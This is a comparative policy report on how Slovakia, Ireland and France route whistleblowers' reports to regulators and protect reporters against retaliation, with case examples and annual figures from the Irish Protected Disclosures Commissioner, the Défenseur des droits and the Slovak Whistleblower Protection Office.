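Slovakia already has part of what the Défenseur wants. According to its Whistleblower Protection Office, if the office suspends an employer's measure, the worker has 30 days to challenge it in court and can get free legal aid regardless of income. Ireland has done more to provide psychological support. TI Ireland launched a free specialist service for whistleblowers and their families in 2023, and had referred 45 people to it by the end of 2024. The service is fragile, however, because Ó Giobúin lists only one remaining member of its panel.

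### Advice from the authority or from a charity

The Slovak arrangement is easier for the worker, who explains the matter once and can stay with the same office from the first call to a court decision. Its staff also know what prosecutors need, and the office has powers over the employer, whereas a charity can only write letters, find a lawyer or campaign.

But an authority has duties that can conflict with the worker's interests. The Défenseur must sometimes pass a suspected crime to the prosecutor, and Ireland's Commissioner may have to inform the police about a case he has accepted. A worker who is still undecided needs to talk to someone without triggering official action, and a solicitor bound by privilege is the safest choice. The Slovak office advises employers on their internal channels and later rules on retaliation by the same employers. A worker may also need advice on challenging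 the authority itself. Three reporters asked the Irish courts in 2025 for permission to challenge the Commissioner's handling of their reports, and his staff could not reasonably have advised them on this.

Ó Giobúin found that access to independent outside advice is among whistleblowers' strongest protections against retaliation. TI Ireland has an interest in that finding, and workers who seek advice early may also be more careful in other ways. The finding is still plausible, because advice before a report can prevent mistakes that a court can't fix later.

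Charities are not fully independent either. Three government departments help to fund Transparency International Ireland's services, and the charity runs a programme for employers with 38 member organisations. Limited capacity is a larger problem, as the charity says that demand for its legal advice exceeds its funding. On balance, a worker should speak first to an independent adviser, whether at a charity or at a separate public body like Belgium's human rights institute. That only works if the state pays for enough lawyers, and Ireland's waiting lists suggest that the Irish state does not yet do so.

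## Sending a report to the body that can act on it

A worker who reports outside their employer has to reach a body with power over the wrongdoing. Regulators have narrow remits, and one workplace problem can fall under two or three of them. In Ireland, the Protected Disclosures Commissioner must find a recipient for every report he receives within a statutory deadline. France relies on its 41 external authorities to forward reports that belong elsewhere, and on the Défenseur des droits to direct people who don't know where to go.

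### How the Irish Commissioner chooses a recipient

Reports reach the Protected Disclosures Commissioner by three routes. Workers can write to him directly. Public servants can, in certain circumstances, report to a minister, who must pass the report to him within ten days without considering the allegations. Prescribed persons, mostly regulators, send him reports that fall outside their own field. Of the 411 reports he received in 2025, 61 came from prescribed persons, and the other 350 came in fairly equal numbers from ministers and workers. The Health Information and Quality Authority, which inspects health and social care services, sent 36 of the 61.

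Staff read the whole report and may phone or email the reporter to clear up anything they don't understand. They may also ask a possible recipient what its remit covers, without revealing who the reporter is. They do not screen the report because, according to the Commissioner, the law neither requires nor permits screening, the recipient would have to repeat the work, and there isn't time.

Ireland's Commissioner transmitted 383 reports in 2025, in whole or in part, out of 411 received and 17 carried over from the year before. Germany's federal reporting office, by contrast, checks reports first and passes on only a small share. Under the Irish rule, no central office can wrongly discard a good report, but regulators receive many grievances and have to assess each one.

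If no prescribed person fits, the Commissioner's second choice is an "other suitable person". Once he selects one, it is legally required, at a minimum, to acknowledge the report and carry out an initial assessment. The Health Service Executive, the national health service, received 80 reports this way in 2025, more than any other body. The Workplace Relations Commission received 56 and the Defence Forces 25. The Commissioner can also split a report between recipients, and he made 482 transmissions in total that year.

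Some of these choices need a fair amount of legal research. In one case an anonymous reporter told Revenue, the tax authority, that a company was importing products without the CE mark, the label that declares conformity with EU requirements. Revenue kept the parts of the report within its remit and sent the rest to the Commissioner. He chose the National Standards Authority because it is the prescribed person for standards and certification, but it objected that it had no power to investigate or prosecute misuse of a mark. The Commissioner accepted this and chose the consumer protection regulator, which can bring prosecutions. His staff could not work out in the time available whether the report fell within the matters for which that regulator is prescribed, so he sent the report under both legal bases, and the regulator accepted it.

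In another case, a worker at an accommodation centre for people seeking international protection reported staff behaviour to HIQA, which inspects such centres. HIQA agreed that the matter was its responsibility, but the regulations that list prescribed persons predate this part of its work. A worker who reports to a body that is not prescribed for the subject may not have reported in the way the Act specifies. To avoid putting the worker's protection at risk, HIQA sent the report to the Commissioner, who sent it back to HIQA as an "other suitable person". HIQA has repeatedly asked for the regulations to be updated, which would require several government departments to coordinate.

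### The time limits

The Commissioner has 14 calendar days from receipt to transmit a report or accept it himself. The recipient then has 7 days to object, and the Commissioner has another 14 to decide on the objection and, if he accepts it, find another recipient. A contested report can therefore take 35 days to reach its final recipient, or 45 if a minister used the full ten days beforehand.

The office can extend only the first period, and did so for 72 reports in 2025. Recipients often complain about their seven-day period, which usually includes five working days or fewer and is the same however long the report is.

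A recipient may object to a report only on the ground that the matter is outside its remit. It cannot object that the reporter isn't a worker or that the allegation isn't wrongdoing in law, since those are questions for the initial assessment. In 2025 recipients objected to 43 reports (the Commissioner's annual report also gives the figure as 44). The Commissioner, whose decision is final, accepted 14 objections and rejected 29.

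Recipients thus contested about 11% of the reports transmitted, and fewer than 4% had to be moved. That is a low error rate for an office that often has to learn a new field in ten working days. But the rate includes only mistakes that a recipient noticed within a week and chose to contest. It excludes cases where a regulator accepted a report and then did little with it.

The Protected Disclosures Commissioner calls the limits "unrealistic and unhelpful" and has been asking the government to change them since before the law was passed. He wants the power to extend the last 14 days in complex cases, where the recipient usually knows the field better than his own staff. Sending a report to the wrong body can delay it by months, so an extra week or two to avoid that seems worthwhile. A fixed maximum would be sensible, though, because the reporter can't make the office move faster.

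### After transmission

The Commissioner's role ends when a recipient accepts the report. If the recipient finds evidence of wrongdoing, it must take "appropriate action", which can range from a large investigation to a reminder to staff. It can also close the file at the initial assessment, for example because the reporter does not meet the technical definition of a worker. The Commissioner encourages recipients to look into such allegations anyway as part of their normal business, but he cannot require them to. Some regulators use such reports as intelligence when planning inspections.

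Some reporters come back to him to complain that the recipient ignored their first report or failed to deal with its substance. The new report may well go to the same body, because it is often still the most suitable one. That body may then close the new report as repetitive. In theory, a reporter could repeat this process indefinitely without anyone outside the recipient looking at the allegation.

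### When the recipient may be involved

Before sending a report on, the Commissioner must consider whether doing so would put the reporter at risk of serious penalisation or lead someone to conceal or destroy evidence. He also considers the size of the organisation and whether it has a working channel for reports. These checks matter because he sometimes sends a report to a senior person in the accused organisation. This can be reasonable, because the head of an organisation is often best able to put things right, and there may be no outside regulator with power over its internal management.

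One worker at a statutory body wrote to a minister about poor training, legal compliance and computer systems, and about bullying by senior managers. The Commissioner sent the bullying allegations, and a complaint about the treatment of staff with disabilities, to the Workplace Relations Commission. He chose to send the rest to the chair of the body's audit and risk committee, because the report implicated some of the senior management. The chair asked him not to, explaining that they had no staff or liability insurance and could do nothing about any wrongdoing they found. The Commissioner sent it anyway, because he thought the chair only had to make an initial assessment and could then refer the matter to someone else. The chair eventually accepted the report.

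This kept the report away from the managers it accused, which was probably most important, but it left serious allegations with someone who had no means of investigating them. The Commissioner can impose legal duties on a recipient but can't provide the staff to carry them out.

The risk check is at the centre of a court case against the Protected Disclosures Commissioner. According to Irish Legal News' *Protected Disclosures Commissioner can exhibit disclosures in aid of his defence*, a whistleblower named O'Rourke says she told him explicitly that the office of the Secretary General, the most senior official in the Department of Defence, was complicit in the wrongdoing and its cover-up. She says she also told him not to forward her report there. He sent it to the Secretary General, and the department later closed it as a repeat of an earlier report.

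O'Rourke argues that the Commissioner should have accepted the report himself, and that his decision breached the Directive, the Irish Act and the principle that nobody may judge their own case. The Commissioner's defence relies partly on eight overlapping reports he received in January 2024, which named the same three people and which he considered together as well as separately. On 29 September 2025 the High Court allowed him to show it the related reports, with names and identifying details removed. Ms Justice Nuala Jackson found this necessary for his defence and proportionate. Her ruling concerned only the evidence, and in April 2026 the Commissioner still expected the main hearing later that year.

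On these facts O'Rourke's complaint looks strong, since a risk check seems to have little point if it lets a report go to an official accused in it. But an automatic bar would let any reporter rule out a recipient by accusing its head. It would also send more reports to the Commissioner, who has no power to punish anyone. Using an audit committee, as in the other case, might avoid these problems where one exists.

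The courts have so far given him broad discretion in choosing recipients. EU Whistleblowing Monitor reports that a judgment of 12 December 2024 reaffirmed this discretion in a dispute with very similar facts.

The Act gives reporters no right to object to the choice of recipient. They receive an explanation and can apply for judicial review if they disagree. A recipient that objects gets a decision within 14 days, but a reporter can wait far longer for a court. *McLoughlin -v- The Protected Disclosures Commissioner and Ors* (O'Donnell, 2026) was lodged in 2024 and decided on 10 March 2026. A general right to object might overwhelm the office, given how many reports a few people already send it. A narrower right, for reporters whose report accuses the proposed recipient, would be easier to manage and would cover the cases where a wrong choice does the most harm.

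### Reports with no other recipient

The Commissioner accepted 17 reports in 2025, in whole or in part, because he could find nobody else to take them, compared with nine in 2024 and 14 in 2023. He assesses these reports as any other recipient would. He asks whether there is prima facie evidence of wrongdoing (enough, on the face of it, to require an answer), whether the matter is clearly minor, and whether the report repeats an earlier one without adding anything.

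In one such case, a reporter complained that the head of a government department had refused to provide them with representation at a Labour Court hearing. The official code of practice says that appropriate representation, if requested, "should be accommodated". The Commissioner took this to mean that an employer had to allow a representative to take part but did not have to find or pay for one, and he closed the case.

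By the end of 2025 the Commissioner had closed only three of the 17 new reports. Another five, all from one person, were on hold until related court proceedings finished. Most of the others were still at the initial assessment, including six that also came from a single person. One or two people therefore account for 11 of the 17. The Commissioner accepts that some assessments have taken longer than he would like, but he sees no ongoing risk in them that needs urgent action.

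Several older cases did end with a referral. He assessed three related reports from 2023, found prima facie evidence and passed the matters to two other regulators. In a fourth case, he decided to refer some matters to the police and others to Revenue. He sometimes seems to need to look into the facts before he can tell which body has the power to act, and the 14-day limit leaves little time for that. A report he takes on as a last resort can therefore still end up with another body, but later.

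When the Commissioner cannot find a recipient, the cause may be a gap in regulation, and he reports such gaps to the government. For example, the body that registers Irish trade unions checks their returns and rules but has no remit over internal governance disputes, whereas Northern Ireland has an independent officer for them. HIQA also still does not inspect most accommodation centres for people seeking international protection, a gap the Commissioner calls unacceptable.

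There has been more progress on home care. The office received 12 reports about home support services in 2025 and sent many of them to the Health Service Executive, which had approved the providers. In December 2025 the government published a bill that would make providers register and give HIQA the power to monitor them. The Commissioner had drawn attention to this gap earlier, though it isn't clear how much his warnings contributed. He was better placed to notice it than any single regulator, because each regulator mainly sees reports in its own field. If someone reported a general-purpose AI model, he would have to start looking for a recipient in the same way. The AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules for these models.

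### How reports move between French authorities

A French external authority that receives a report outside its field can send it to another authority on the official list or to the Défenseur. The Défenseur may redirect the report to a body not on the list, but it cannot make anyone accept a report, so it relies on persuasion and good contacts. Since March 2023, it has brought the authorities together in an informal network, which has produced a directory of contacts and a guide to what each authority covers.

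The volume has grown very quickly, as the figures from the Défenseur des droits show:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to all authorities that sent in figures | not available | 4,629 | 10,505 |
| Requests to the ten authorities that were busiest in 2023 | 1,349 | 3,287 | 7,460 |
| Investigations opened | not available | 1,198 | 1,228 |
| Referrals to a prosecutor | not available | 25 | 53 |

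These numbers are rough. Thirty-eight authorities sent in a report for 2024 but only 33 did for 2025, and they count differently. Some include anyone who claims to be a whistleblower, while others count only requests within their own field.

Requests more than doubled while the number of investigations hardly changed. In 2024 there was one investigation for about every four requests, and in 2025 one for about every nine. This must be partly because many of the new requests did not need investigating. The financial markets regulator hears from savers with questions about possible scams, and the national order of doctors hears from patients unhappy with their care. But the authorities' resources have barely grown either, so some reports that deserved an investigation may not have got one. The figures don't show how much each explanation contributed.

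Authorities with more than 25 requests a year handled 40% of them under the whistleblowing procedure in 2024 and 39% in 2025. These shares depend partly on practice, since some authorities sort requests before they open the procedure, while others put everything through it. A request handled outside the procedure can still be useful. It may be a good report that reached the wrong authority, and authorities can keep even weak or minor reports in mind when they plan later inspections, as the anti-corruption agency does.

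The load is very uneven. Twenty-five authorities are in the busier group, and the others that sent in figures average about five requests a year. Public visibility explains some of this, and so does the choice of bodies on the list. It includes the committee that compensates victims of nuclear tests and the national blood service, neither of which has much reason to receive reports of wrongdoing. It also includes the health authority HAS, which has no inspection powers and in 2025 passed on almost every report it received.

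The list does not include the regional health agencies, which can inspect hospitals and care homes. In one case an employee gave recordings to the national order of nurses to support a report about a nurse's treatment of a vulnerable person. The regional health agency, though not on the list, suspended the nurse, who was later struck off. The Défenseur wants these agencies added. It has also noticed that reports keep arriving about public service employment law and the auditing of accounts, for which no authority is listed.

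### The proposal for direct referral

The problem in the HIQA case also exists in France, on a larger scale. For example, the labour ministry's central directorate receives reports that the local labour inspectorate should handle. Of the two, only the directorate is on the list. On a strict reading of the rules, a listed authority may send a report only to another listed authority or to the Défenseur. The directorate therefore can't send the report directly to the inspectorate and has to send it to the Défenseur, whose staff only forward it there. This extra step delays the report, and the people who made it often lose track of where it is.

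The Défenseur des droits recommends amending the law and the decree so that a listed authority can send a report directly to any body able to deal with it, with a reminder of the duty of confidentiality. The Défenseur would then handle only cases where it is unclear which body is competent or whether that body can handle the report properly. Until the rules change, it favours reading them flexibly, so that contacting an unlisted body counts as one way for an authority to handle a report.

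Referring reports directly to unlisted bodies would remove a pointless step, and the case for it gets stronger as the numbers rise. But it would also make it harder to find out what happened to those reports. Listed authorities must have a formal procedure and trained staff, and they send the Défenseur yearly figures, while other bodies send no figures on what they did with a report. Asking the receiving body to confirm the outcome would solve most of this problem.

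In March 2026 the justice ministry told the Défenseur that it was committed to revising the list of authorities and the scope of the decree. That should help with HAS and the regional health agencies. Removing all doubt about direct referral would also require changing the 2016 law, but the ministry's commitment covers only regulations.

Several external authorities would go further and create a single point of entry for all reports. The Défenseur considers this premature until the list has been corrected, and refuses to run such a service itself because the volume of reports would crowd out its work with whistleblowers. Its refusal is understandable, since the French authorities together receive about 25 times as many requests as Ireland's Commissioner, who already struggles to meet his deadlines.

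Each transfer also means that more people could work out who made the report. Inspectors at the French nuclear safety authority discuss with the reporter how likely the employer is to suspect the reporter, and whether an inspection could uncover the problem without revealing that anyone had reported it. They weigh both before acting. A central office that forwards reports to many sectors could hardly do this itself, so the reporter's safety depends heavily on how the recipient handles reports.

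### Reports that go straight to the regulator

Many workers can report directly to the body that can act, without going through a central office. The Central Bank of Ireland's *2025 Report on Protected Disclosures* records 384 disclosures, of which 380 came directly from reporters and four from the Commissioner. The Commissioner's list shows 20 reports sent to the bank. Objections, repeat reports or different ways of counting might account for some of the difference, but even if the bank received 20 this way, about 95% of the disclosures would have come directly from reporters.

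The bank has a dedicated team for disclosures, with its own form and a freephone number. The 384 disclosures it received contained 412 separate allegations, and it had moved 169 of these to investigation by the end of the year. Half of the investigations it closed in 2025 had taken 28 weeks or longer. Counting older cases, 41 allegations contributed to results such as closer supervision, public warnings or enforcement. A contested transmission can take 35 days, which is a fairly small part of the wait when an investigation takes 28 weeks. The Commissioner has no similar results to publish for the reports he passes on.

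People who work in finance evidently know who their regulator is, and the Commissioner adds few reports in that field. The bank's total slightly exaggerates the difference, because it also includes disclosures that people who are not workers made under a separate law on financial supervision. Workers also report directly to other regulators. Revenue received 241 disclosures in 2025, up from 171, according to the Irish Examiner's *Protected disclosures made to Revenue up 40% in 2025* (2026). EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *First Official Report on Whistleblowing Reports Published* records 989 external reports across all public bodies in 2023, only 87 of which workers made directly to the Commissioner.

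The Commissioner is still useful. In workplace safety, unlike in finance, a large share of reports start elsewhere and are passed on to the regulator. The Health and Safety Authority's *Annual Report of Protected Disclosures 2024* counts 56 reports, of which 26 came from the Commissioner or another prescribed person. The number of reports is also a poor measure of a central office's value, because the few it handles in a well-regulated field may be the ones that would otherwise have led to no action. A state with limited money would probably do best to pay first for a staffed desk at each large regulator, and to keep a small central office for workers whose problem has no obvious regulator.

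## Protecting the reporter against retaliation

Even if a report reaches the right regulator within a fortnight, the employer can still dismiss the person who made it. Every member state must ban retaliation, so the worker's protection depends on how early someone can stop it. In Slovakia, an employer needs a public office's consent before dismissing or demoting a reporter who holds a special status. In France, the Défenseur des droits can certify soon after the report that the person is a whistleblower, which may influence an employer or a judge but does not block a dismissal. In Ireland, the worker can bring a claim only after the employer has retaliated.

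### Who gets protected status in Slovakia

Slovakia has had a protected status for whistleblowers since 2014. Under the first law, people applied for this status to the labour inspectorate, according to Transparency International Slovakia's *Protection of Whistleblowers in Practice 2025* (2026). In *Stanovisko generálneho prokurátora Slovenskej republiky* (2026), an opinion for the Constitutional Court, General Prosecutor Maroš Žilinka considers that this protection proved insufficient in practice.

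Slovakia's present rules are in Národná rada Slovenskej republiky's *Zákon o ochrane oznamovateľov protispoločenskej činnosti* (2019), usually cited as Act 54/2019. The act lets the Whistleblower Protection Office decide what an employer may do to a protected reporter, but the office does not grant protected status. A prosecutor grants it for reports of crimes, and the authority that handles the offence grants it for reports of administrative offences.

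Only a "qualified" report leads to the status. It must be able to help clear up serious wrongdoing, or help identify or convict the person responsible. Serious wrongdoing means a long list of crimes, any other crime with a maximum prison sentence above two years, and administrative offences for which the maximum fine is at least €30,000 or depends on a calculation. The reporter must also have acted in good faith, which here amounts to the Directive's test of reasonable grounds. If in doubt, the authorities must assume good faith until someone proves otherwise.

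A reporter can apply for protection when making the report or at any time during the proceedings, and can request the same protection for a close relative who works for the same employer. If the report qualifies, the prosecutor must grant protection without delay. Protection begins when the employer receives written notice, so the employer learns who made the report. A reporter who doesn't want that can instead ask for written confirmation of having made a qualified report, but the confirmation doesn't restrict the employer.

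If the prosecutor refuses, the reporter has 15 days to ask a superior prosecutor, directly or through the office, to review the case. The superior prosecutor has another 15 days to decide. Administrative authorities follow the same procedure.

Žilinka describes the prosecutor's decision as a formal and preliminary assessment. It is meant to protect the reporter when reprisals are most likely, and a full inquiry into the facts would take too long to do that. A worker can therefore hold protected status well before anyone knows whether the allegation is true.

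### Asking the office for consent

Once a worker has the status, the employer needs the consent of either the worker or the office to take a legal step in the employment relationship, such as a dismissal, demotion, pay cut or transfer. The employer doesn't need consent for steps that give the worker an entitlement, or when the job ends because of a legal fact that the employer has no say in. For professional soldiers, the employer needs consent only where military service law says so.

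The employer has to name the measure it wants to take and justify it. In its guide for employers, *Protected whistleblower at the workplace*, the Whistleblower Protection Office asks them to submit the employment contract and documents that confirm the reasons for a termination. The office then gives the worker a chance to comment. It must decide simple cases at once and all others within 30 days. The employer's statutory deadlines stop running in the meantime, so it does not lose the right to act while waiting for an answer.

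The office may consent only if the employer proves that the measure has no causal connection with the report. Suppose a hospital wants to dismiss a protected accountant for false expense claims. It could show that its auditors had found the claims before the accountant reported anything, and that it had dismissed other people for the same thing. If the hospital can't prove that there is no connection, the office must refuse, and a dismissal without consent is void. The employer cannot appeal, although the office's decision can be reviewed, according to the Whistleblower Protection Office's *Compulsory information*.

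Under the Directive's burden of proof, an employer has to justify its action against a worker only in court, when the worker may have been without wages for months. Slovakia requires the employer to justify the action before taking it, while the worker is still working and being paid.

The rule has gaps, though. It covers only legal acts, so it doesn't stop a manager from mistreating someone in other ways, such as leaving them out of meetings or turning colleagues against them. It applies only to employment and public service, and doesn't help a supplier whose contract the company cancels. It also lasts only as long as the job, so someone on a fixed-term contract loses protection when the contract runs out.

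Protection also expires three years after the criminal or administrative proceedings end, or earlier if the reporter gives it up. Reporters lose protection if they are convicted of a false accusation or perjury connected with the report, or if the authority that granted the protection establishes that the report was not made in good faith.

### Suspending a measure already taken

Many reporters never apply for the status or don't qualify for it. They can still ask the office to suspend a measure that the employer has already taken, such as a dismissal, if they believe it is connected with their report and they ask within 15 days of learning of it. The office then sets the employer a reasonable deadline to prove that there is no connection, and must suspend the measure if the employer fails to do so.

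The suspension lasts 30 days from the day the worker receives the office's confirmation. If the worker asks a court for an urgent order within that time, the suspension continues until the court's decision on the request becomes enforceable. For example, a worker who learns of a dismissal on 1 March must apply to the office by 16 March. If the confirmation arrives on 25 March, the worker has until 24 April to go to court.

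A suspension fills the gap the Directive leaves in interim relief, since a court may need weeks to consider even an urgent request. The reporter's relatives, people who helped with the report and staff who run the employer's internal channel can also ask for one.

The office may take part in a court case if the reporter is a party. *Účastníctvo Úradu na ochranu oznamovateľov v súdnych konaniach* (Leontiev and Kačaljak, 2026) reports that courts have treated this right inconsistently, and examines whether the state has a good reason to treat reporters differently depending on their employment status. The inconsistency could leave a worker who has relied on the office to face the employer's lawyers alone.

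### The Slovak figures

The Whistleblower Protection Office publishes the number of requests of each kind and how many it dismissed. These are the totals from its opening in September 2021 to the end of 2025:

| | Requests | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Employers asking for consent to a measure | 37 | 13 |
| Workers asking to suspend a measure | 66 | 17 |

The office refused consent in about a third of cases and dismissed about a quarter of the workers' requests. At most 49 measures were therefore suspended, and probably fewer, because some workers may have withdrawn their requests or settled with their employers.

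Prosecutors and administrative authorities granted protection to 115 people over the same period. Employers made 37 requests for the office's consent to a formal measure, so most protected workers probably never faced such a request. Having to justify a dismissal to an outside body may have put some employers off. Others may never have intended to dismiss anyone, and the figures don't show how many employers were in each group.

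The number of people granted protection fell significantly in 2025 compared with the previous two years, although the office received far more submissions. The office can do little about this directly because prosecutors and other authorities decide who is protected. It has trained administrative bodies that receive reports, worked more closely with the labour inspectorates, and produced a manual on how to grant protected status.

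Fines are meant to deter conduct that consent and suspension don't cover. The Slovak Whistleblower Protection Office's *I'm facing retaliation* gives a maximum fine of €100,000 for an employer that retaliates. Individuals who retaliate, or try or threaten to, can be fined up to €6,000, or €12,000 for repeated violations within two years. In 2025 the office imposed eight fines at first instance, totalling €122,200, an average of about €15,000. Some of them may have been for other breaches, such as revealing a reporter's identity. Italy's and Spain's authorities can also fine employers, and the Spanish maximum is ten times the Slovak one.

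### How certification works in France

French law automatically protects anyone who meets the legal definition of a whistleblower, without granting a formal status. However, a person may not know for certain that they qualify until a court rules. Since 2022 the Défenseur des droits has been able to certify earlier that a person meets the definition, and it is the only French authority that can do so.

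A reporter can ask for certification as soon as they have made the report, without waiting for the employer to react. They send the Défenseur the report and the supporting documents. To apply the legal definition, its staff check whether the person acted in good faith and in the general interest, whether the law covers the information, and whether the report went through a permitted channel.

The Défenseur then usually sends its first analysis to the employer for comment. It skips this step if contacting the employer could lead to retaliation or interfere with the handling of the report. Finally, it issues an opinion telling the reporter whether the law's protections apply.

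The opinion does not address whether the employer has retaliated, so the Défenseur can issue it faster than it could complete a full inquiry. Since 2023 it has given between 30 and 40 positive opinions a year on status alone. That is far fewer than the complaints it receives from whistleblowers, which rose from 306 in 2023 to 929 in 2025, according to the Défenseur des droits. But many people who complain want something else, such as directions to the right authority or help with retaliation that has already begun.

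France's Défenseur des droits can certify that a person is a whistleblower. The certificate does not change anyone's legal position or bind judges or employers, but it has value because of the Défenseur's constitutional standing. An employer will expect a lawyer or an association making the same statement to take the client's side.

Hearing the employer first gives the opinion more weight. Several employers replied to the Défenseur's first analysis by promising to pay particular attention to the whistleblower's situation. This may have prevented some retaliation, though an employer can easily make such a promise.

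One public official reported racist remarks that colleagues had made in a messaging group, and the colleagues then turned on the official. The official used the certificate to obtain a transfer to another department, which was useful, although it meant that the person who had reported the racism had to move.

Courts have also relied on the Défenseur's view. A police officer who had reported colleagues' misconduct to the police inspectorate received a warning and challenged it. The Paris administrative court of appeal noted in its reasons that the Défenseur had recognised the officer as a whistleblower in 2022. In a private-sector case, an employment tribunal adopted the Défenseur's reasoning and stressed that it came from an "institution de la République".

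### The Défenseur's inquiries and the French courts

If an employer has already retaliated, the Défenseur can investigate the measure, recommend that the employer withdraw it, and submit its analysis to the court. In one case, a teacher received a letter of reprimand after reporting possible offences against a pupil. The Défenseur considered the letter retaliation and recommended removing it from the teacher's file, which the administration did. Years later, the file still contained correspondence about the report, which every personnel manager could read. The employer removed that too at the Défenseur's request.

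The Défenseur des droits also helps prevent retaliation by insisting on confidentiality. In one case, an employee reported suspected fraud through a company mailbox that only the legal director could open. The director told the employee's manager the same day, in an email with the employee's name in the subject line. In 2025 an employment tribunal followed the Défenseur's analysis and awarded the employee €5,000 for the breach, the first such award that the Défenseur knows of. Breaching confidentiality is also a crime in France, punishable by up to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine.

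Employers rarely admit that they are punishing someone for reporting, so most disputes are about the reason they give instead. The Défenseur has developed two tests for assessing that reason.

**Proportionality.** A punishment that is far too severe for the fault can be retaliation even if the worker did something wrong. One company dismissed a long-serving employee for gross misconduct shortly after the employee made a report. It had never disciplined the employee before and seemed to have tolerated some of the conduct it later cited. The Défenseur has made this argument in several court cases, but the courts have not yet ruled on it.

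**Transfers.** Public employers may move an official in the interest of the service, and reporting a colleague often makes it difficult to work together. The Défenseur accepts a transfer after such a report only if the employer shows that no other measure would have worked. It treated one reassignment as retaliation because the employer had not tried anything else, such as mediation.

French judges can quickly suspend a transfer that may be unlawful. A member of the gendarmerie, the military police force, reported breaches of aviation safety rules to the judicial authorities. His superiors decided that going outside the service had destroyed their trust in him and transferred him. An urgent-applications judge suspended the transfer because there was serious doubt that it was lawful. This is much like a Slovak suspension, except that the worker had to go to court to get it.

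Several judgments on the merits have followed the Défenseur's submissions. A psychiatrist lost a management post at a hospital after reporting the conditions in which it confined patients. The administrative court relied on the Défenseur's analysis, found retaliation and annulled the decision. An employment tribunal annulled the dismissal of a water company employee who had told managers that safety procedures were not being followed and that the company was giving false information to the water inspectors.

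The Défenseur's help can also lead to other support. Public employers in France must protect their staff from threats and harassment and compensate them for any harm, but this duty doesn't normally cover disputes with a superior. In late 2024 the Paris administrative court of appeal ruled that an accountant who had reported irregularities should not have been refused this protection. The court used the Défenseur's finding that none of the complaints about her work justified ending her posting early.

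These cases show that a non-binding view can influence a judge, but they do not give a success rate, because the Défenseur chose which ones to support and describe.

### Claims after the event in Ireland

Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner has no role in protecting reporters against retaliation. He cannot certify a reporter, suspend a dismissal or fine an employer. Workers have to pursue remedies themselves under the Protected Disclosures Act 2014, which the 2022 reform strengthened.

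The quickest remedy is interim relief from Ireland's Circuit Court, which a worker normally has to request within 21 days of the dismissal. At this stage the worker doesn't have to prove the whole case, only that there are likely to be substantial grounds for arguing that the dismissal resulted wholly or mainly from the report. If the judge accepts this, the employer may agree to take the worker back until the full hearing. If it refuses, the court can order it to keep the contract in force for the purposes of pay and benefits. Since 2023, workers have also been able to seek interim relief against penalisation short of dismissal.

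The worker brings the main claim to the Workplace Relations Commission, a public body that settles employment disputes, and can appeal its decision to the Labour Court. The worker must bring the claim within six months of the penalisation or dismissal, but the Commission can extend this to twelve months if the worker had reasonable cause for the delay. The employer must prove that the report was not the reason for the penalisation or dismissal.

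Compensation can reach 260 weeks' pay, compared with 104 weeks for an ordinary unfair dismissal. Someone earning €800 a week could receive up to €208,000. The Commission can also order the employer to reinstate a dismissed worker. The worker can instead bring a civil claim against the person who caused the harm, but cannot use both routes for the same harm. Penalising a reporter is also a criminal offence.

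On paper, interim relief in Ireland is fairly close to the protection in Slovakia, since a dismissed reporter in either country can stay on the payroll while the dispute continues. But Ireland requires more of the worker in the first three weeks. In Slovakia the worker only has to write to the office, which then puts the question to the employer. In Ireland the worker has to prepare a court application just after losing a salary, usually with a paid solicitor, because Transparency International Ireland's free legal centre doesn't represent clients in court. A worker who spends those weeks on the employer's internal appeal, as many people would think sensible, may miss the deadline for interim relief.

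### Can automatic protection shield misconduct?

The Irish approach does benefit employers by leaving them free to manage their staff until a court orders otherwise. Slovak employers lack that freedom, and they object that a worker who expects to be dismissed for good reason can file a report first and become very hard to remove.

The Slovak government made this argument in December 2023, when it said that people, particularly police officers, were overusing or abusing the protected status. Its bill would have let employers ask for a review of the decision to grant that status. The government withdrew the bill in February 2024 but included a similar review in a December 2025 law, which the Constitutional Court suspended before it took effect.

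The objection has some merit. The employer has no right to be heard before the prosecutor grants the status or to challenge the decision afterwards, although a reporter whose application fails can ask for a review. Žilinka opposed the 2025 law, but he acknowledges that prosecutors themselves see a defect in the present one. They can end the protection if the report was made in bad faith, but not if they discover that an honest report never met the conditions, for instance because the worker had not learned of the facts through work.

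The status arguably does not protect misconduct, because the employer can still ask the office for consent. In its order suspending the new law, *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky PL. ÚS 19/2025-48* (2025), Slovakia's Constitutional Court noted that the office already weighs the employer's position against the worker's when it decides on consent or suspension. The office has refused consent in only a minority of cases, which gives this view some support.

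Žilinka adds that an employer able to demand repeated reviews could use them to pressure the reporter. This might harm the reporter a second time and undermine trust in the protection. The Constitutional Court was also concerned about people who had already reported under the old rules, because they could not take that decision back if the state made their protection easier to remove.

Still, the consent test is stricter than the reply suggests. An employer has to prove that there is no causal connection with the report, and sometimes there is one without any intent to retaliate. If a team can no longer work together because one member reported another, a transfer is connected with the report even if the employer has tried everything else and wishes the reporter well. The French test would allow that transfer as a last resort. The Slovak office probably could not consent to it unless the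 worker agreed.

The same difficulty arises if an investigation into the report uncovers the reporter's own misconduct. One employee had helped mislead customers on the employer's instructions and later reported it. The Défenseur recognised the employee as a whistleblower and considered that the employer could punish the employee's own fault but not the reporting. That distinction is sound, but a Slovak employer would have to prove that the punishment was unconnected to the report that revealed the fault.

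Letting prosecutors withdraw protected status when a report turns out not to qualify would probably fix the defect they complain about. The reporter should be able to challenge a withdrawal, just as they can now challenge a refusal. The employer would not need a right to demand reviews, which is the part of the government's proposal most open to abuse. The office could also have narrow discretion to approve a transfer at equal pay when the employer has exhausted the alternatives. Neither change would make it easier to dismiss someone for reporting.

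### What reporters obtain in the end

Awards to reporters who win their cases vary widely. In 2025 a French employment tribunal awarded more than €1 million to a doctor and department head whose employer had dismissed him after he told his superiors about possible crimes by a colleague. The amount was unusually high because the doctor had a large salary and many years of service. An administrative court in Paris awarded €4,500 to an assistant whose employer, a chamber of trades, had told the entire staff who had made a report.

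Penalties for employers that retaliate are often small relative to their means. In 2025, a French court fined a large foreign bank €75,000, the legal maximum, because its French subsidiary had harassed two employees who exposed a tax evasion scheme.

Slovakia's Whistleblower Protection Office may grant a reward to someone who made a qualified report, even if the employer pays them nothing. The reward can be up to 50 times the minimum wage, and the office may grant it, for example, once a prosecutor has filed charges. The office takes lost earnings into account, among other things. Nobody has a right to the reward, and the courts cannot review the office's decision.

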